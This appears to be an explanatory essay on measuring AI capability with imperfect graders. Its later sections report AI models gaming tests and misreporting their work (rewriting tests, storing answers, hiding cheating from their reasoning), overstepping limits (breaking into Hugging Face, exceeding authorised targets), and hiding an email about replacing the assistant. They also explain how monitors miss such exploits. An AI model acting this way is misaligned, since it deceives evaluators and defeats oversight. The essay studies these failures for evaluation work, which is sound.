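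Checking an answer against a key also doesn't show how the model reached it. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model judge a full reference solution, so that the judge can reject correct answers with bad reasoning. This requires even more from people than an answer key does.

**Expert judgement** is less reliable than an answer key, but it is available for some problems that have no key. Mathematicians can often follow a proof they couldn't have found, although they take much longer than a computer to check it. A long, unfamiliar argument may also contain an error that nobody notices for years.

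**Model judges** are fast and can assess almost anything, but their false-positive rates are often far too high when correct answers are rare. In the same MATH-500 comparison, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If one attempt in 1,000 were correct, only about one in 400 of the attempts this judge accepted would be correct. Zhou and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that a judge's false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was judging got stronger.

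The order of the last two graders in the table isn't fixed, because a model judge may do better than people on some tasks. To show that it does, an evaluator needs evidence from a grader higher up the table.

OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows how much the kind of grader matters. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* includes 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a computer can check the argument, and a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim. Otherwise, somebody has to read the whole argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If each manuscript took a week to check, one mathematician would need about 14 years to check all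 722.

The size of such a release is weak evidence of how much of it is correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model tries 4,000 open problems and solves 400 correctly. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 would accept 360 correct solutions and 360 wrong ones, so half of the 720 manuscripts would be wrong. OpenAI's results may be far better than this. Outsiders can check the manuscripts that have Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI's grader or reading every argument.

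### Using the model's own answers as the grader

When no good grader exists, an evaluator can try to get the training signal from the model itself. The simplest way is to sample several answers, treat the most common as correct, and reward those that match it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

At the start of training in that study, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong attempts disagreed with the majority and correctly got nothing. The 92% is misleading because on the other 63% of questions, every rewarded attempt was wrong. In a longer run from another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising as the model's attempts increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

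An independent check can prevent much of this. In one method, the majority answer earned a reward only if the system could also prove it in Lean. Training this way gave an average score of 35.4%, compared with 35.6% for training on the true answers. The method works only for questions that can be stated in Lean and whose answers the system can prove.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different kind of agreement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together across many different questions. The labels might say whether each of 2,000 claims is true, or which of two answers is more helpful. For a labelled set *D*, the method tries to maximise

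$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all the other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, *P* is the model's own probability for that label, *I* counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels express a single idea. The second rules out contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. It also helps to prevent the trivial solution of giving everything the same label.

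Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and asks the model for the most likely label given the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions that the new label causes.
4. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where *T* shrinks over time so that the search becomes stricter.

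The process repeats until the examples have labels, then the model trains on them. The search can recover from bad early labels because it revisits earlier examples. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

On three of the four tasks in the table, ICM came within about a percentage point of training on the correct labels. On the fourth, it beat training on ordinary human labels.

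| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school word problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

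The model clearly beat people only on the last task. Five human annotators got about 60% right on 100 test pairs. They were experienced readers and writers but not specialists in identifying authors, so beating them is a modest standard for superhuman ability. Still, training on their labels would have limited the model, while ICM brought out nearly as much of its ability as correct labels did.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores answers, and used its scores in RL to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. Another reward model graded both assistants, so this comparison also depends on a model's judgement.

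ICM can only bring out a concept that the model already has and that stands out in the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun". They asked the model which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model could have spotted the word, but nothing in the task indicated that the word mattered.

The labels can also be perfectly consistent but track the wrong concept. Suppose an evaluator uses ICM to sort proofs of open conjectures into correct and incorrect ones. If the model can recognise a convincing style of proof but not a subtle error, the most consistent labels may describe which proofs *look* correct. Contradiction checks may miss this, because two convincing proofs of the same false statement can both be labelled correct without contradiction.

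Wen and colleagues knew ICM had worked on the blog posts because the bloggers had stated their gender. For a task that nobody can do or check, the evaluator would have only the labels and the model's confidence in them, and both could look the same whether the labels were right or wrong.

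## How exploited graders make a model look more capable than it is

A grader can accept a wrong attempt even when the model has not found a weakness in the grader, as when a judge overlooks a subtle gap in a proof. In grader exploitation, the attempt earns its score through a flaw in the grader or the test environment. For example, a program may recognise the test inputs and return stored answers.

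*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the score is no longer a valid measurement. A longer account from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the model doesn't have to break an explicit rule. Many models don't treat their exploits as cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of exploiting attempts included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as ordinary problem-solving.

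The difference from honest error matters most in training. With random errors, the grader's sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* are fixed, so the model can earn more only by raising its success rate *p*. But if some kinds of wrong attempt reliably fool the grader, the model can raise *f* by producing more of them, and the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla\,\text{reward} = (s-f)\,\nabla p + (1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

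The first term makes the model better at the task and the second makes it better at fooling the grader. When success is very rare, ∇*p* is tiny, so the second term can easily dominate.

### Kinds of exploitation

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the solution, either in the test environment or online. In grader gaming, it produces something that scores well without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests or writing code that works only for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides cases by what needs fixing, which is either a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing or, when the rule is reasonable, a bug in the environment that lets the model get around the challenge. The boundary between these two categories is fuzzy because the rule and the environment define the task together.

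Software repair tasks are prone to solution contamination because they usually come from bugs that somebody has already fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how an evaluator gives the model an old version of a project and tests the model's repair. If the evaluator prepares that version carelessly, it may still include the project's later history, which contains the real fix.

An open conjecture has no answer to leak, unless someone settles it in the meantime. A model can therefore exploit only the grader or the formal statement, as in the Lean submissions that redefine a term.

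### Why hard tasks are the most exposed

Exploits make up a larger share of successes on hard tasks than on easy ones, even if the model exploits the grader equally often on both. Suppose it exploits the grader in 2% of attempts. On an easy task that it solves honestly in 60% of attempts, about 3% of its successes are exploits. On a hard task that it solves honestly in 0.1% of attempts, about 95% are.

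Models also tend to use exploits more often on harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden solution and a bug in three puzzle games and added a program that recorded whenever a model used either. They made each game harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the five models and most of the games, exploitation rose with every step. Each rate is rough because it comes from only ten games, but the pattern was fairly consistent.

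An experiment on a model's internal signals suggests that lack of progress may contribute more to cheating than difficulty does. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that weakening a signal associated with a task going badly cut cheating from 97% to 39%, while weakening a signal for a task that was hard but progressing cut it only to 77%.

Harder tasks don't always lead to more exploitation, because the exploit may get harder too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports lower exploitation rates on difficult programming problems than on simpler ones, and attributes this to the exploit being harder to carry out. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the exploitation rate was lowest on a classification task with no signal in it. Tasks are vulnerable when the exploit is much easier than the honest solution, which is likely if the task is beyond human ability but its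 grader is ordinary software.

### A race between the exploit and the honest route

Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability 0.00001 per rollout and exploits the grader with probability 0.001. In 10,000 rollouts, it will exploit the grader about ten times and have a 10% chance of at least one honest success. The first reward comes from an exploit 99 times out of 100, and training then reinforces the exploit exactly as it would a real solution.

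Now suppose that each rollout either attempts the task honestly or uses the exploit, that the exploit always works, and that honest attempts get no better. As the exploit spreads, the model makes fewer honest attempts:

| Share of rollouts that use the exploit | Honest successes per rollout | Average number of rollouts to an honest success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 |
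| 90% | 1 in 1 million | 1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |

The evaluator would see the average score stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply to 99%. Real learning on a hard problem can produce the same curve, as in the toy model of rare success.

Once the exploit dominates, training is unlikely to make honest attempts common again. In a group of eight rollouts with seven exploits and one honest failure, the failure gets an advantage of −0.875, so training discourages honest attempts. If the honest attempt succeeds, all eight rollouts score 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from having done the task properly.

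Exploitation can hide a real capability. Suppose a model honestly solves a task in 1% of its attempts, so that 1,000 samples would almost certainly include a success. If training leads it to use an exploit in 99% of its rollouts, and its honest attempts still succeed 1% of the time, only one rollout in 10,000 is an honest success. An evaluator who samples the trained model 1,000 times and discards the exploits has about a 90% chance of finding no honest success. Discarding the exploits avoids a false positive, but concluding from the remaining samples that the model can't do the task would be a false negative.

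### The race in real training runs

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested whether models turn to an exploit because they rarely earn rewards honestly. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that tested their code, though the prompt did not suggest doing so.

In about the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests included checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. The models then went back to solving the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that always passed, and this became their dominant strategy. All five repeats with each model went through the same three phases.

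With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back to it. Easier problems differ from harder ones in more ways than how often they earn a reward, so Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit took over in both models. This is stronger evidence that models switch to the exploit because rewards for honest solutions are scarce, although the experiment tested only small models and an unusually easy exploit.

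Some remedies for the exploration bottleneck can also help the model find exploits. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and noted when exploits made up at least half of the rollouts in a run. Sampling more rollouts per problem could make this happen earlier, because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up. Training on easy problems before hard ones also led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, and correct answers to them are too rare to compete strongly with the exploit.

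This is consistent with Wu and Tang's result with easier problems. Their easier training set provided more honest rewards throughout training, whereas an easy-to-hard order provides them only early on. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator, fitted to earlier runs, to help choose better orders, which delayed the takeover by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders.

How often a model exploits the grader before training doesn't determine when exploitation takes over. In one comparison, the model that exploited more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point. In another set of runs, the prompt showed some example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. At first, most of the programs that did so were ordinary wrong solutions. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

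Exploitation can dominate a training run that would have tolerated a larger number of accidental grading errors. This is probably because storing answers works the same way on many problems, so rewarding it on one problem makes the model more likely to do it on others. A mistaken solution that happens to pass is usually specific to its problem.

Some models are slow to learn exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were trained on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and they learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't generalize exploiting from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, but each of their environments had a single loophole, which may have made it easier for the models to generalize.

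### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Models that learn to exploit graders in training can also exploit tests they never trained on. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. Most of the models they tested date from 2025.

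| Setting | What counts as exploitation |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a feedback link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
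| Programming, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, known score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highest |
| Multiple choice, known reward | Choosing a harmful action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

Every leading model exploited the grader at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

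To measure the effect of RL, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was made by training the first with RL for reasoning, though one pair also had some preference training in between. In every pair, the second model exploited more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a rate from 5% to 13.5%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found much more exploitation in a model trained with RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3.

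Some of the increase may come from greater ability. The models without reasoning training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model has to make some progress before it can exploit the test. The researchers didn't have access to the training data, so they couldn't tell whether RL had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

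Suppose a model honestly solves 20% of a set of tasks both before and after RL, but after RL it exploits the grader on 13.5% of the remaining tasks instead of 5%. Its score rises from 24% to about 31%, although it has become no better at the tasks.

Allowing more reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models exploited graders more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited graders as much or more with no reasoning.

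Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two ways to reduce exploitation. One was to let the model skip a task or stop if it thought the task was impossible. In data entry, this brought the exploitation rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7%. It worked less well in programming, and only the OpenAI and xAI models improved much across the three settings where the researchers tried it.

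The other approach was to tell the model not to use the specific exploit. This helped every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose exploitation rate was already low. It nearly eliminated exploitation in sales but made only a modest difference in programming. An evaluator would probably do worse in practice, because writing such an instruction requires knowing the exploit in advance.

General warnings seem to help less. In *BAITBENCH*, an instruction to produce valid work lowered the exploitation rate by only about six percentage points, and the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by eight. Across all models, tasks and prompts, 57% of judgements classed the submitted solution as an exploit. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding exploitation reduced it in all five models they tested but didn't end it.

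Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models often took several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Their weights didn't change between games, so an exploit can replace honest attempts within a single long test without any training.

### Cheating in agent benchmarks

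The experiments above were designed to make exploits easy to find. Hamin and Edelman instead used an AI tool to search transcripts of CAISI's past evaluations for cheating. The last column shows the minimum share of all transcripts in which they could attribute the model's success to cheating.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Successes due to cheating, as a share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
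| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked at later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Cheating at these rates would hardly change a model's score on the two public benchmarks. But the rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases, and they average over easy and hard tasks. A single exploited success could still make a model look able to do a task that it otherwise always fails.

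The share is much larger on difficult tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. About one in six apparent successes on those tasks therefore gave little evidence of whether the model could do the work as intended. The 16% isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figures, which are shares of all transcripts instead of only the successful ones. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR adds that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it.

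In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by METR and Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

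### Whether an exploit is itself a capability

One could reasonably object that a model that fools a grader has still accomplished something, sometimes something impressive. Exploiting the bug in Q\*bert, for example, really did score millions of points. According to NIST, when researchers built impossible versions of common tests, more capable models generally cheated more often, which suggests that exploitation can take skill.

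An exploit is good evidence of a capability, but often of a different one from the capability in the name of the test.

| What the model did | What it shows the model can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Found an existing solution | Search for and recognise a solution | Whether it could have produced one |
| Stored the answers to the tests | Work out what the tests check | Whether it can write a program that works on other inputs |
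| Crashed a server | Disrupt that server | Whether it can use the intended vulnerability |
| Redefined a term in a conjecture | Get a false claim past that checker | Whether it can prove the conjecture |

Whether an exploit matters outside the test depends on whether it would also work there. NIST points out that a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up someone else's later fix. A model that passes by copying that fix may fail at real repairs. But crashing a server can harm its owner even if the attacker doesn't use the vulnerability the evaluator had in mind. An evaluator who discards that attempt for breaking the rules would score the intended task correctly but lose evidence of a dangerous ability.

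In the more serious Hugging Face attack, the agents gained the ability to run their own code on the company's servers. This is strong evidence that they could break into real systems when working together, but weak evidence that any one of them could do so alone, because they shared credentials, tools and discoveries over several days. It also doesn't show that they could solve the tasks they had been given, many of which had no solution.

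## How evaluators detect exploitation and score the affected runs

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could do software tasks, but the result depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its success rate from how long the task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate falls to 50%.

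METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

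| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Both cheating and a shortage of long tasks contribute to the spread. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few runs on those tasks can move the curve a long way. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours, because Opus solved some of the hardest tasks. The curve falls to 50% only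 if the model fails some long tasks, and for Sol the number of those failures depended on the scoring rule.

### What each scoring rule assumes

Suppose an evaluator gives a model one attempt at each of ten tasks. The model honestly solves five of the six shorter tasks, fails the other, and exploits the grader on the four longest. Suppose also that it would have solved one of those four honestly if the exploit hadn't been available, so the right score is 60%.

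| Scoring rule | Score | Honest successes implied among the four exploited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits count as failures | 5 of 10, or 50% | 0 |
| Exploited runs left out | 5 of 6, or 83% | 3.3 |
| Exploits count as successes | 9 of 10, or 90% | 4 |
| What the model could really do | 6 of 10, or 60% | 1 |

In general, if there are *S* honest successes, *F* honest failures and *C* exploited runs, and the model would have succeeded honestly in a fraction *h* of the exploited runs, the right score is

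$$\frac{S + hC}{S + F + C}.$$

Counting exploits as failures sets *h* to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Leaving the runs out gives the same score as setting *h* to *S*/(*S* + *F*), the success rate on the remaining runs. That is a poor estimate if the model mostly cheats on the hardest tasks. When METR left out Sol's cheating runs, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

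Leaving out runs where the model cheated can also mislead when every run is on the same task. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in five of ten runs and would fail the other five without cheating. If it cheats in four of those five, leaving out the four gives a score of 83% (five of six), while counting them as failures gives the correct 50%.

Some evidence suggests that real runs behave like this. In 85% of the cheating transcripts in *Breaking Bad*, the internal signal of a task going badly was stronger just before the model cheated than ten to twenty turns earlier. But many of these tasks were impossible, so they would have gone badly anyway, and the signal became similarly strong at some point in 73% of the transcripts without cheating.

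Counting exploits as failures underestimates a model's ability when it cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* found that models tried to cheat more often on tasks where scores varied a lot between runs, and it interprets that variation as a sign that the tasks were at the edge of the models' ability. Some of the runs with cheating would probably have succeeded without it, though the study had only 20 tasks and three runs per model on each.

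An evaluator also has to decide how to score a run in which a model tries to cheat, gains nothing, and then solves the task properly. Failing every run that includes an attempt to cheat would score a real success as a failure. For one task in *BAITBENCH*, the judges counted reading the hidden answers as exploitation only if the submitted solution used them.

How evaluators should score runs with exploits depends on the claim they are testing. To show that a model has a capability, they should count exploits as failures, so that every remaining success is legitimate, provided they have caught all the exploits. To show that a model lacks a capability, they should count exploits as successes. If the model still falls short of a dangerous level, the scoring of exploits can't have hidden the capability, although weak elicitation still could have. Excluding the runs suits neither claim unless cheating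 is unrelated to both the difficulty of the task and how the run is going.

METR's usual rule supports the modest claim that Sol could do tasks of at least about five hours half the time. This is a lower bound, so it can't show that Sol was safe, which would require an upper bound. The rule suited to showing that a capability is absent gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure, so the test provided no useful upper bound on Sol's ability.

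### Reading the transcripts

These rules work only if the evaluator knows which runs involved cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

Each method of flagging exploits misses some cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two methods on a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: looking for unusually high scores, and having another model read the output. The first found three exploits and the second found four, including two that both found. If the methods missed exploits independently of each other, the expected total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. But the numbers are tiny, and the methods may well have missed the same cases, since an exploit that earns an ordinary score with ordinary-looking code could escape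 both.

To test its monitors on more cases, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. In 1,000 runs with 50 exploits, such a monitor would catch 40 to 45 of them and flag about 48 honest runs, so people would have to read fewer than 100 transcripts. METR warns that MALT contains few natural examples and that many of those it produced by telling models to misbehave are obvious. Subtler exploits would probably be harder to catch.

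Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses a monitor that sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and people review the transcripts behind its published results. Even so, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts them at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

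A monitor can also become less useful if the evaluator trains against it. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about exploits. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model's reasoning no longer revealed the intent behind it. An evaluator who uses RL to elicit a capability is therefore better off fixing the flaw in the grader than subtracting points whenever the monitor flags an exploit.

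This makes a falling rate of detected cheating hard to interpret. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one tracker. The model may rarely cheat, or it may cheat in ways the tracker misses.

### Tasks made impossible

People can disagree about whether a model succeeded honestly on an ordinary task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this problem by making honest success impossible. They change the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, a program that is supposed to identify prime numbers might have to reject 7 to pass the tests. The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any program that passes must have broken the rules.

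Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes one expected answer. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. Of these pairs, 349 come from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Another model wrote code that counted how many times the test had called it and returned a different answer the second time.

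These percentages don't carry over to ordinary tasks, because a model that cheats when it has no honest way to pass may not cheat when it has one. The 76%, for example, doesn't mean that three quarters of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench successes were fake. The method does provide a large set of confirmed exploits for testing monitors. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%. In one case that Opus missed, the cheating model claimed to be keeping its code compatible with an older version.

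*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) removed 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting impossible SWE-bench tasks because their changed test files were broken and, for example, wouldn't compile. Such faults make the published SWE-bench rates less exact, because a model that repaired a broken file might look like it had cheated, and a model that would have cheated might fail anyway.

Later experiments record honest behaviour more carefully. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used ImpossibleBench problems with 20,111 agents from six leading models, and told the agents to write ABORT and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Evaluators can then distinguish an agent that reported the faulty test from one that just failed it.

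Newer models may also recognise the method. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in one test of this kind, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would on an ordinary hard task.

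Evaluators can plant a clue to the answer, instead of making the task impossible, and see whether the model uses it. *CheatBench* (2026) counts finding the clue separately from acting on it. The older models in its comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than newer models and acted on fewer of the ones they found. A model may therefore have a low cheating rate on such a test partly because it didn't search very well. The rates for current models range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

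### What undetected exploits do to a score

Suppose that a fraction *a* of all runs are honest successes and a fraction *c* are successful exploits, and that the evaluator catches a fraction *d* of the exploits and counts them as failures. The reported success rate is then

$$a + c(1-d).$$

Because exploits make up a larger share of successes on hard tasks, missing some of them distorts the score more there.

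| | Honest successes | Exploits | Reported score if 90% are caught | Reported score if 50% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 60% | 5% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| Hard tasks | 2% | 20% | 4% | 12% |

In the bottom right case, five out of six apparent successes are exploits, even though the monitor is about as good as those Zhong and colleagues tested on SWE-bench.

Successful runs on hard tasks are rare, so reviewers can often read all of them. A reported score of 12% on 100 runs means only 12 transcripts to check. Recognising an exploit is harder. METR says this sometimes requires familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code, and that it may lose confidence in its reviewers as models improve. On a task beyond human ability, a reviewer may be unable to tell a clever but legitimate shortcut from an exploit.

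### Tests the model cannot reach

Reviewing is easier when a second scorer has already scored the work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) sets up research tasks with two scorers. The agent can read the first scorer and, in some tasks, edit it. The second runs in a separate container and recomputes the result on data the agent can't see. A solution that relies on memorising the visible data or tampering with the first scorer should do badly on the second.

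SWE-bench runs its tests on whatever project files the agent leaves behind. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls those files, so it checks agents against a record they can't edit.

Hidden tests don't catch every exploit. If a model copies a programmer's real fix from the internet, the code will pass any correct test, and only the transcript shows where it came from. Sol also found ways to learn about hidden tests through its submissions, so keeping a test out of the model's files isn't enough if the model's code runs alongside the test.

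Hiding tests can also lower honest performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, cheating on their impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on the solvable tasks. It also prevented the test edits that Claude Opus 4.1 mostly used to cheat, but not tricks such as recognising a particular test and returning its expected answer.

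### Running the task again

Each scoring rule assumes a value for *h*, the share of exploited runs in which the model would have succeeded honestly. An evaluator can instead measure *h* by repairing the flaw and rerunning those tasks. In the ten-task example, the model would solve one of the four repaired tasks, giving it the correct score of 60%.

METR made repairs like this when it enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026. It changed or removed some tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored, then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. A repair closes only the loophole that somebody noticed, so the new runs need checking too. A repair can also change the difficulty of the task, as hiding the tests did.

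Clarifying the instructions is easier than repairing the task, and sometimes it works very well. In a simulated hacking test by AISI, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. The first result may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, which is a good reason to rerun a test with clearer rules before counting a model's behavior as cheating.

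Prompting has reduced cheating less for other models and tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. METR added instructions, such as not to cheat, to a task that o3 often exploited, but they made almost no difference.

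Letting models stop and ask for a person when they found an error in the task helped more on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues found that this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option can also make a test understate a model's capability, because the model may stop on a hard task that it could have solved with more effort. Honest performance did fall slightly.

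### How METR still reached a judgement

Despite having no robust measurement, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It didn't believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

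The trend is good evidence against the largest estimate, 270 hours. By Lee's figures, the longest time horizon rose from about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Another four months at that pace would give about 30 hours. Reaching 270 hours from 12 would take about four and a half doublings, or more than 13 months. The trend helps much less in choosing between 11 hours and 71, especially since the estimate for Opus was so uncertain.

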